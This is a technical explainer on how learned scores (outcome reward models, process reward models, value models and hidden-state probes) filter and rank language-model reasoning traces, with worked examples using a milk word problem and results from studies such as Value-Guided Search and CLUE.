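# Filtering AI reasoning traces with learned value and reward scores

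## What is being filtered, and by what score

Large language models work through problems in mathematics, science and programming by writing out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning and the final answer together form a reasoning trace. One model can write many traces for the same problem, and some will be wrong, so developers often generate more than they need and filter them, which means choosing which to keep. Sometimes an answer checker can make this choice without a learned model, by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against a set of tests. Many problems have no checker, so developers use a learned score instead, which is a trained model's numerical estimate of how good a trace is or how it will probably end.

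### One problem, many traces

The usual name for the model that writes the traces is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. From the problem and all the text so far, it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The next token is drawn at random from these probabilities and added to the text, and the computation repeats. As the temperature T approaches zero, the token with the highest z is always drawn, so repeated runs give the same trace. At ordinary temperatures, repeated runs give different traces. Suppose a policy has just written "68 − 18 =" and gives 50 a z that is 3 higher than the z of 60, with every other token far behind. It will write 60 about 4.7% of the time at T = 1 and about 1.4% of the time at T = 0.7. Every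 later token depends on which number was drawn, so drawing 60 can change the rest of the solution.

Repeated sampling exploits this variety. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, up to 10,000 times on each of 128 problems from MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark. At least one sample was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples each, and for 98.44% with 10,000. This share, which they call coverage, is the most that any filter could achieve by choosing among the samples, and the selection methods they tried on these problems fell far short of it.

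If a policy has a 40% chance of producing a correct trace on each problem in a hard set, ten traces sampled for one problem will include at least one correct trace with probability 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. On average, six of the ten will be wrong, and sampling alone doesn't identify them.

Wrong traces also use computing power. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, split traces into steps of about a sentence each and counted an average of 456 steps per trace for QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, on problems from the AIME competition for high-school students. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that long traces often repeat themselves and get stuck in unproductive loops. *TRACES* (2026) reports that looping is more common in incorrect traces than in correct ones and suggests stopping generation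 early when looping appears.

Traces are also filtered for training. STaR, a well-known method, samples traces, keeps those that reach the right answer, and trains the model on them. But a trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems whose structure lets a program check every step. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces used the wrong quantities but had no syntax or arithmetic errors. It is less clear how much harm such traces do as training data. A model that the same team trained on lightly scrambled traces scored 60.1% on the hardest problems, against 58.0% for the model trained on clean ones, although none of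 the first model's own traces passed the check. Whether an invalid trace counts as bad data seems to depend on whether the goal is correct answers or valid reasoning.

### Three learned scores

An easy problem is enough to show how the scores differ. This one comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021). Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold some at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn? The answer is $616.

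An outcome reward model reads the complete trace and estimates the probability that its final answer is correct. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step: how likely is it that this step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it? A value model looks ahead. It reads a prefix, meaning an unfinished trace from its start up to some token or step, and estimates

V(prefix) = P(the finished trace is correct, if the policy writes the rest).

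The table applies all three to four traces for the milk problem. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Trace | First step | What follows | Answer | Outcome score of the complete trace | PRM score of the first step | Value after the first step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 68 − 18 = 50 | 200 gallons in all, 176 sold | $616 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Slip carried through | 68 − 18 = 60 | 210 in all, 186 sold | $651 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
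| Slip repaired | 68 − 18 = 60 | "wait, that is 50", then 200 and 176 | $616 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Two slips that cancel | 68 − 18 = 60 | 60 + 68 + 82 = 200 (it is 210), then 176 | $616 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The three traces that open with the slip have the same PRM score and the same value at that point because their text is identical up to there. A value of 0.80 means that if the policy continued from the slip a hundred times, about eighty of the continuations would end at $616. The value falls in the trace that goes on to add up 210 gallons without correcting the slip. By the last token, there is nothing left to predict, so a value model and an outcome reward model are estimating the same thing.

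Unlike a PRM score, the value of a prefix equals the average value of its possible continuations, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each. If this policy makes the slip 10% of the time and otherwise writes the clean first step, the value before it writes anything is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935.

A value is therefore specific to one policy. If the policy were better at catching slips, the value after "68 − 18 = 60" would be higher, even though the step would be just as wrong. In practice, value models are often used with policies other than the ones they were trained on. Wang and colleagues trained their value model on completions from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used it to guide models of up to 14 billion parameters, so its scores were, strictly, estimates of the small model's chance of success.

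Judging a whole trace with a PRM requires combining the step scores, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Under either rule, the repaired trace in the table scores at most 0.04. Multiplying also penalizes longer traces, so twenty steps that each score 0.97 give a product of only 0.54. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither rule makes sense for values, because each value already estimates the end result and successive values depend on each other. The natural choice for values is to use the last one.

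A score's name does not reliably identify its type. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) warns in a footnote that some authors use "PRM" (process reward model) for models that behave like value functions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the confusion to training many PRMs on labels that record how often a policy succeeds when it continues from a step, which is what a value model is trained to predict. Deciding what counts as a step is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues split their traces at blank lines, which works for short solutions. Wang and colleagues consider steps too hard to define in long traces, so their value model can score after any token. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, can also produce any of these types of score.

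### When a wrong step is not fatal

Learned filters for mathematical reasoning go back to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem from a version of GPT-3, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one, which improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier made a prediction after every token, so it was already a kind of value model, though it was used to rank complete answers. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps, released 800,000 of the labels, and found that these trained a better reward model than outcome labels did. Since then, the models that generate solutions have become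 much better at correcting themselves, and Puduppully and colleagues observe that the prominent published training recipes mainly reward final answers and leave out step-level feedback.

PRM scores and values diverged as policies became able to correct their mistakes. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that language models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" and that solutions which go off course quickly become unrecoverable. A wrong step by such a policy has both a low PRM score and a low value, so it hardly matters which one a filter uses. The choice matters a great deal when the policy usually repairs the slip, because the step then has a low PRM score but a high value (0.04 and 0.80 in the table).

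In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) came close to measuring the value of a prefix that ends in a wrong step. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google, had answered correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. These rates correspond to values of roughly 0.96, 0.78 and 0.59 for prefixes that any sound PRM should score near zero. When the alteration changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% went wrong, a value of about 0.36. These values are probably on the high side, because the sample included only questions the model had already solved. On GSM8K the model mostly continued as if the altered step were not there,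 and it corrected the error in words in only 1.6% of cases.

A policy may also recover more easily from an error that a researcher plants than from one it makes itself. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of several open models. The DeepSeek-R1 models they tested still gave the right final answer to 55–78% of the GSM8K problems with the error left uncorrected in the reasoning. Without planted errors, reasoning that reached a wrong conclusion preceded a right final answer in at most 1.9% of cases. But that figure covers only recoveries made after the reasoning has ended.

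Lee and colleagues studied errors that three reasoning models had made themselves in their traces. Only 14.4% of the wrong steps led to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% never fed into an answer, many of them because the model dropped the approach they belonged to, and 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right. Another language model judged which steps were wrong, so its mistakes affect these percentages. The 14.4% is a share of wrong steps, not of traces, and it can't be converted into a value because a model can abandon nine errors and still fail on the tenth. It does suggest that the lowest step score in a long trace is weak evidence about how the trace will end.

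Conventions for labelling PRM training data differ on how to treat repaired steps. One convention marks the first wrong step and stops there, because it is unclear what "correct" means afterwards. The labelling instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) count a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the trace ends well. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also labels the steps after the first error. Steps that build on the error are incorrect, and a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach is correct. Under those rules, "wait, that is 50" gets a good score, while the mistake before it keeps its bad score.

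### Three uses and two kinds of mistake

Which score is right depends on what the filter is for. One use is to choose the answer to return, after the policy has finished several traces. Any score that covers a complete trace will serve, and outcome reward models exist for this purpose. Another is to stop generation early by dropping a prefix that looks unlikely to succeed. Here the value is exactly the quantity at stake, and a low PRM score can mislead, since the policy may be about to fix the step. A filter can also select training data. Developers often know the answers to their training problems, so an answer checker can remove the wrong ones, and a learned score earns its keep by judging the steps. The trace with two slips that cancel would pass any answer check; a good PRM would catch it. (Reward models also have a use in training that is not filtering: *Enhancing Large Language Model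 Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes how their scores can serve directly as the reward that updates the policy.)

A filter rejects traces that score below a threshold and keeps the rest. A false rejection discards a trace that was correct or would have become correct, and a false acceptance keeps a trace that is wrong.

Suppose the 40% policy writes 1,000 traces, 400 correct and 600 wrong, and a filter rejects 480 of the wrong ones and 60 of the correct ones. The filter falsely rejects 15% of the correct traces and falsely accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Of the 460 traces it keeps, 340 are correct, or 74%. The false rejections matter little when choosing an answer from ten samples, because the chance that at least one correct trace survives is still 98.4%. The filter does less well at selecting training data, because about a quarter of the traces it keeps are wrong. If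 it had made the same decisions a quarter of the way through traces of equal length, it would have saved about 40% of the tokens, but it would also have stopped 60 traces that would have reached correct answers.

False rejections are hard to measure because a rejected prefix has no final answer to check. Its true value is its chance of reaching a correct answer, so if a filter drops prefixes with a true value of 0.3, on average three in ten would have succeeded. Counting these false rejections requires letting the policy finish the traces that the filter would have stopped.

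Even for finished traces, the count depends on the answer key. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained serious errors, but one of the three sample problems they printed has one. Six people at a party drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of 36 sodas, which leaves 14. The printed solution counts 3 extra sodas as drunk and gets 11. An answer checker that used this solution would reject every trace that correctly answered 14.

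## Training a value or reward model to score traces

To build a learned score, a developer samples traces from the policy on problems with known answers, labels the traces or their prefixes, fits a model to predict the labels, and tests it on other problems. The model is usually a language model with a new output layer. Zhang and colleagues, for example, took a mathematics model and replaced the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with two small layers that output a single number at the end of each step.

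The test set needs problems that are absent from the training set, as well as new traces. If traces of the same problem appear in both sets, the model can learn that problem's answer, or how often the policy solves it, and score well on the test without judging any reasoning. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, split their data so that no problem has traces in both sets.

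### Ways to label a prefix

The labels that take the least compute come from the trace's own final answer. An answer checker grades the answer 1 or 0, and the developer copies that grade to every position, so one generation and one check turn a 10,000-token trace into 10,000 labelled prefixes. The labels are noisy because each records the outcome of a single continuation, so a prefix with a true value of 0.80 gets a 0 one time in five. All 10,000 labels also come from the same outcome, so they carry far less information than labels from 10,000 separate trials would.

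A more precise label is the share of successes when the policy continues the same prefix several times. Researchers call these continuations roll-outs and the averaging Monte Carlo estimation. The average is an unbiased estimate of the success probability V, as *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) explains for question answering, but it is rough at practical sample sizes. With N roll-outs, the standard error is √(V(1 − V)/N), which is 0.18 when V is 0.5 and N is 8. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that four roll-outs from a prefix with V = 0.5 give at least three successes 31% of the time.

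Roll-outs take a lot of compute. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) estimates that labelling every token of a T-token trace, with N roll-outs per token, takes about N·T²/2 generated tokens. For 10,000 tokens and eight roll-outs, that is 400 million tokens, as many as in 40,000 complete traces. Labelling only 25 evenly spaced points would still take as many tokens as 100 traces. *TRACE* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive method that arranges the continuations in a tree. Each branching point gets the success rate of all the endings below it, so one ending helps label every prefix that leads to it.

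Some pipelines convert the share of roll-outs that reach the right answer into a yes-or-no label. In one setting, Zhang and colleagues marked a step correct if any of eight roll-outs reached the right answer. This label measures neither the step's value nor its correctness, since a prefix with a value of 0.2 passes 83% of the time, and the milk problem's incorrect step "68 − 18 = 60", which has a value of 0.80, almost always passes.

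A person or a model has to read reasoning steps to judge them. Zhang and colleagues compared all three sources of step labels by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each. They tested how well each PRM picked the best of eight answers and how well it found the first wrong step in ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people had marked the errors. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

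| Source of step labels | Training samples | Accuracy, best of 8 | F1, first wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roll-outs | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three PRMs rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The PRM trained on roll-out labels was slightly better at choosing answers, while the one trained on human labels was much better at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The differences in choosing answers were small, though, and majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs. Keeping only the samples where the roll-outs and the model judge agreed on the error's location removed 60% of the data, and a PRM trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

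Human labels are expensive, especially in fields such as law and medicine, and labels from model judges are noisy. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that one judge, QwQ-32B, scored an F1 of 40.1 on olympiad problems when asked to judge every step and 65.4 when asked to locate the first wrong one. With the second prompt, 18.3% of its judgments were unusable. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that PRMs often give high scores to plausible wrong steps, and attributes this partly to training sets in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones.

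*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids step labels by training a PRM from final results alone. It assumes that a trace is correct exactly when all its steps are, which is false for every trace that recovers from a mistake, such as the repaired milk trace.

### Why copied labels recover a probability

Copied labels look crude because they give a sound first step a 0 whenever the trace later fails. For a value model they are nevertheless the right labels. Take one prefix, and suppose the policy finishes it correctly with probability V. Among the training traces that pass through it, a fraction V carry the label Y = 1 and the rest carry Y = 0. Binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, charges a model that outputs f

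loss = −[Y ln f + (1 − Y) ln(1 − f)].

The average over those traces is

L(f) = −[V ln f + (1 − V) ln(1 − f)],

and its derivative is

L′(f) = −V/f + (1 − V)/(1 − f) = (f − V) / (f(1 − f)).

The derivative is negative when f is below V and positive when f is above it, so the loss has a single minimum, at f = V. For the prefix "68 − 18 = 60", where V is 0.80, the average loss is 0.500 if the model outputs 0.80, 0.640 if it outputs 0.95, and 0.693 if it outputs 0.50. The model therefore learns to output 0.80, even though every training label is 0 or 1.

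Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved the same result for squared error. They argued that outcome labels are therefore better than step labels for choosing among unfinished solutions. They tested a value model trained on outcome labels on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. With the value model guiding each step, their 7-billion-parameter policy solved 78.7% of the puzzles, compared with 11.7% for a majority vote over 100 unguided attempts.

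The derivation assumes that many training traces share the same prefix. That holds for the problem statement alone, but after a few dozen tokens almost every prefix is unique and has only one label. A model could reach zero training loss by memorizing the 0/1 labels, and its outputs would be useless as probabilities. The values are useful only if the model scores similar prefixes similarly, which requires training on many varied problems and checking the model on held-out ones.

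The model must also be flexible enough, and its input must keep the information in the prefix that is relevant to the result. Subhnil and colleagues make this point about probes, whose only input is a network's activations. If the activations lose some of that information, a probe can at best predict the average success of all prefixes with the same activations.

Finally, a value is specific to one policy, so the policy in use must be the one that completed the training traces. The sampling temperature and length limit count as part of the policy, since changing either changes how often a prefix leads to a correct answer.

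### Value-Guided Search

Wang and colleagues built a value model for Value-Guided Search that applies this idea to traces thousands of tokens long. They started from 94,000 public mathematics problems and removed those with ambiguous or uncheckable answers, leaving about 50,000. For each problem, distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in four sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote 14 traces in total. Wang and colleagues cut each trace at four random places, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed each of the 56 prefixes once.

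They then dropped the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 attempts had failed, leaving 2.5 million traces with more than 30 billion tokens. This filter removed broken problems but also valid ones that the policy could not solve, so the value model probably overrates prefixes on very hard problems.

Each completion is labeled correct, incorrect, or unfinished at the length limit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learns to predict this label after every token of the completion, and the probability it assigns to "correct" is the value score. Tokens before the cut get no label, because another model may have written part of what follows them. The method doesn't require dividing traces into steps, and it needs only one completion per cut, whereas the usual roll-out method needs several at every step.

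Unlike the derivation above, the loss function divides each completion's loss by the completion's length, so short completions count for more at a shared prefix. If half the completions succeed after 8,000 tokens and half fail after 16,000, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 0.67, although the true success rate is 0.50. Wang and colleagues equate the loss-minimizing prediction with the true success rate, but the two are equal only if length and success are unrelated. The scores may still rank prefixes well, but anyone who wants to read them as probabilities should check their calibration.

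During inference, the value model guides generation in blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of eight, the policy writes eight blocks in parallel, and the value model scores each one when it ends. The search keeps the four highest-scoring blocks, the policy writes two continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the traces finish. Larger budgets run several of these searches in parallel, which keeps the traces varied. A weighted majority vote then adds up the scores of all traces with the same answer and selects the answer with the highest total. Scoring adds less than 1% to the compute used for generation.

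The tests used 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, another high-school competition. The policies were distilled DeepSeek models.

| Policy size and budget | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion, 256 traces | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion, 128 traces | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion, 64 traces | 59.6% | 61.0% |

A single trace from the smallest policy was correct 19.4% of the time. With a budget of 256, using the value model only to weight votes on complete traces gave 43.2% accuracy. More than half of the six-point gain over majority voting therefore came without search. Choosing blocks at random did worse than choosing them by value, so the scores also help during generation. The search shortened traces by about 12%, from an average of 12,793 tokens to 11,219.

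Best-of-N, which returns the single trace with the highest score, did worse than the weighted vote at every budget. The search lost its advantage when it ended in best-of-N. The value model seems better at improving a group of traces than at picking the best one.

The gain shrank as the policy grew. For the 14-billion-parameter policy it was 1.4 points, or less than two problems out of 120. On AIME 2025, the search scored 59.6%, lower than the majority vote's 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this policy's traces differ too much from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's completions, and they recommend retraining the value model on completions from a similarly capable policy.

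### Process reward models on long traces

Wang and colleagues also ran their search with two existing PRMs, each more than four times the size of their value model. These searches reached 40.2% and 41.6%, barely above the 39.7% from a majority vote without any scores. Both PRMs date from an earlier period, when solutions were short and mostly linear.

Reasoning models write a long exploration, with false starts and second thoughts, and then a tidy solution. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter PRM to score traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model on 1,000 problems. The scores for the two models' explorations overlapped heavily, while those for their final solutions were easier to tell apart. Length can also be a technical obstacle. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) notes that most open PRMs have short context windows, for example around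 4,000 tokens, while traces can run to 32,000.

Labels that stop at the first error are another problem, because they treat everything after it as wrong. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, looked at the 15.3% of ProcessBench cases where a solution contains a wrong step but still reaches the right answer. PRMs judged these especially badly, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned this assumption more thoroughly.

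Combining step scores compounds their errors as traces get longer. If a PRM wrongly flags 1% of good steps, independently, and one flag is enough to reject a trace, it rejects 10% of sound 10-step traces. At 456 steps, the average for QwQ-32B on AIME problems, it rejects 99%. Lee, Lee and colleagues prove a more general result. Under assumptions about how step errors vary and correlate, a PRM's expected squared error on the logarithm of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding error of an outcome reward model has a bound that does not depend on length. In their experiments on 14 subjects, PRMs also fell behind outcome models on the longer traces.

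*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on reasoning models, using 1,236 traces that people labelled section by section. The traces averaged 4,418 tokens and were selected with an automatic check to favour ones likely to contain errors. The best PRM found the wrong sections with an F1 of 29.2. A version with ten times the parameters got 26.4, and GPT-4-turbo, prompted to act as a critic, got 40.8. These figures depend on the cutoff between good and bad scores. Ranking the sections within each trace needs no cutoff, and by that measure the best PRM's lowest-scored section was wrong 49% of the time. The PRMs' F1 stayed fairly stable as traces got longer, while the prompted critics got worse. So longer traces probably cause more trouble in combining section scores into a verdict on the whole trace than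 in judging individual sections.

Zou and colleagues responded by training a PRM on both the explorations and the solutions in 10,000 traces. The label for each exploratory step combines its similarity to the final solution, a strong model's rating of its logic, and its continuity with the previous step. A separate reward covers the whole trace. They report an average gain of 6.3% when the PRM selects among answers and 12.1% when it selects fine-tuning data. But two of the three step components measure similarity rather than correctness. The label could therefore penalize a dead end that the policy rightly abandoned, because that step may look little like the final solution.

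Other responses to these objections avoid scoring every step. In tests by Lee, Lee and colleagues, the most reliable model across the 14 subjects was an outcome reward model that writes a critique before giving its verdict. It took about 0.057 seconds per trace, over a hundred times longer than a model that outputs a score directly. PRMs still beat ordinary outcome models on mathematics, where the traces were short and people had labelled the steps. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* uses short-context PRMs to guide models that write long traces towards more efficient generation, which is a counterexample to the context-window objection.

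### Testing a score within and across problems

A score has to rank correct traces above wrong ones, and it also has to be calibrated if it is interpreted as a probability. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A calibration check groups traces by score and compares each group's average score with the fraction of its traces that are correct.

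Both checks need repeating at several depths, for example after 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, because a score that works on complete traces may be uninformative early on. At each depth one can compare the score with how the trace eventually ended or, more precisely, with the outcomes of fresh roll-outs. Short traces drop out at greater depths, which changes the mix of problems, so results at different depths are not strictly comparable.

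A model that is well calibrated on average can still score certain kinds of wrong traces too high. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe with this weakness. At the end of wrong traces from an 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of those in which a single step had ruined a recoverable attempt, and to 47% of those that had remained recoverable throughout. These errors had little effect on average calibration because wrong traces were a minority of the data. The probe's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a simple model using eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences.

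Pooling traces from many problems creates a larger issue, because a score can then do well based only on how hard each problem is. For example, suppose the policy solves five easy problems 90% of the time and five hard ones 10% of the time, with ten traces for each problem. Of the 100 traces, 50 are correct, with 45 on easy problems and 5 on hard ones. A score that ignores the content of the traces can still give 0.9 to every trace of an easy problem and 0.1 to every trace of a hard one.

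| Correct trace | Wrong trace | Pairs | Ranking | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 45 × 45 = 2,025 | right | 2,025 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 45 × 5 = 225 | tied | 112.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 5 × 45 = 225 | tied | 112.5 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 5 × 5 = 25 | wrong | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 2,250 / 2,500 = 0.90, and calibration is perfect. But all ten traces of a problem have the same score, so best-of-10 picks at random and solves 50% of the problems, the same as generating one trace. A perfect filter would solve 100%, since every problem has at least one correct trace.

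Within-problem AUROC exposes this. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) computes it from pairs of candidates that attempt the same problem and have different results. For the score above it is exactly 0.5. Bulut shows how the measures fit together:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC,

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from one problem. In the example only 90 of the 2,500 pairs do, so λ is 0.036. Suppose a better score ranked those 90 pairs perfectly and did no better on the rest. Best-of-10 would rise from 50% to 100%, while the pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.900 to 0.918.

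Real data can be just as lopsided. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), on average 99% of the pairs of correct and wrong traces came from different questions. The paper tested a score based on how strongly a model prefers its chosen tokens, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 for traces of the same question. Learned judges' verdicts can also indirectly reflect difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that 15 verifier models were more likely to accept correct answers on easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers had no clear link to difficulty.

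Bulut predicted the results of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces using only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem, and got an AUROC of 0.873, inside the 0.79–0.95 range that papers report for probes. Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes, which reads activations after the first four tokens, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance, and it stayed at chance up to 512 tokens. These results cover early prefixes from one 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't rule out useful scores later in a trace. A probe trained to tell apart attempts at the same problem did find a small signal, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens.

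A within-problem test requires several traces per problem and can use only problems that have both correct and incorrect traces. Pooled results still matter for deciding whether to answer at all. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps every trace for the easy problems and rejects every trace for the hard ones, including five correct traces. Accuracy rises from 50% before filtering to 90% after.

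## Scoring traces from a network's internal representations

A reward model reads thousands of tokens and outputs one number. Just before that number, it has computed several thousand others. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a vector called a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. A policy converts the last layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities. A reward model usually takes its last hidden state h, known as the embedding of the trace, and forms a weighted sum:

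r = w·h + b

Very different embeddings can produce the same reward, so two traces with equal rewards can still differ in ways that matter to a filter, such as whether the reward model was trained on anything similar. A fixed network computes hidden states from the text, so they contain no information beyond what is in the text. They are useful in practice because a network with billions of parameters has already processed the text, and a very small classifier may then be enough to estimate how the trace will end.

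The activations can come from the policy that generates the trace or from a reward model that processes it. The policy's activations are already computed during generation, but they may not represent quality in a form that can be extracted. A reward model requires a separate pass over the text, but it was at least trained to evaluate text.

### Probes on the policy's activations

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success before the policy had written anything. They trained a small network to predict from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt whether the answer would be correct. They repeated this after each tenth of the trace. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older text classifier, on the text alone. Half of the traces in each dataset were correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test traces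 per dataset from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Problems | BERT, before the first token | Probe, before the first token | Probe, halfway | Probe, complete trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Olympiads | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

With Mistral-7B, the probe's accuracy before the first token was 64.7% to 71.8%, between 1.6 and 4.6 points above BERT's. These figures are probably a little high, because they come from the best of many layers, and that layer seems to have been chosen using the test set.

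Before the first token there is no trace to judge, so all of this accuracy comes from the problem. Differences between problems could also affect accuracy in the later columns, because Afzal and colleagues generated only one trace per problem, at temperature zero. Every comparison between a correct and a wrong trace therefore also compares two problems. Such a probe could help decide which problems to send to a stronger model, but these results don't show that it could choose among traces of one problem.

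Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces at words like this, had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each piece, and trained a probe to predict the grade from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. A linear probe was often enough, which fits the finding of *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) that hidden states represent correctness linearly. AUROC was mostly above 0.7 across six open models and passed 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, though that test had only 25 problems.

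For one 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, they also probed the text leading up to each answer. The probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through that text, 69% at the halfway point and 79% at the answer itself. But about 77% of the answers in this data were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have done nearly as well as the probe at its peak. The AUROC of 0.84 at the answer is better evidence that the probe works, because it doesn't depend on how common correct answers are.

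They then let the same model stop at the first answer that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% without reducing accuracy. This rule ends traces that have probably succeeded, whereas a filter rejects those that will probably fail.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, train their small probe on the final answer rather than on intermediate answers, because a model may later revise a correct intermediate answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. The pruning system in *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses final-answer labels. Its scores, averaged over the first quarter of the steps, already tend to be higher for correct traces.

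### CLUE: distance from past successes and failures

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores traces without training a classifier. It takes the difference between the policy's hidden states at the start and end of its reasoning, in every layer. This is meant to cancel out the prompt and leave what the reasoning changed. CLUE averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect traces, mostly from older competition problems. For a new trace, it computes the distance to each average, taking the mean over layers, and accepts the trace if the correct average is closer. To rank several traces, it uses only the distance to the correct average.

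On AIME 2024, CLUE rejected 27% of the correct traces from Nemotron-1.5B and accepted 13% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 80.9%. With the stronger Polaris-4B, it rejected 10.5% of the correct traces and accepted 49% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy was 81.1%, hardly better than the 79.2% it would have reached by accepting every trace. GPT-4o, asked to judge the final response without the reasoning, was 58.6% accurate for Nemotron-1.5B and 80.1% for Polaris-4B.

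Ranking is a harder test, because all the traces being compared come from one problem. Liang and colleagues sampled 64 traces per problem.

| Policy and test | Average trace | Majority of 64 | CLUE's top trace | Majority of CLUE's top 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
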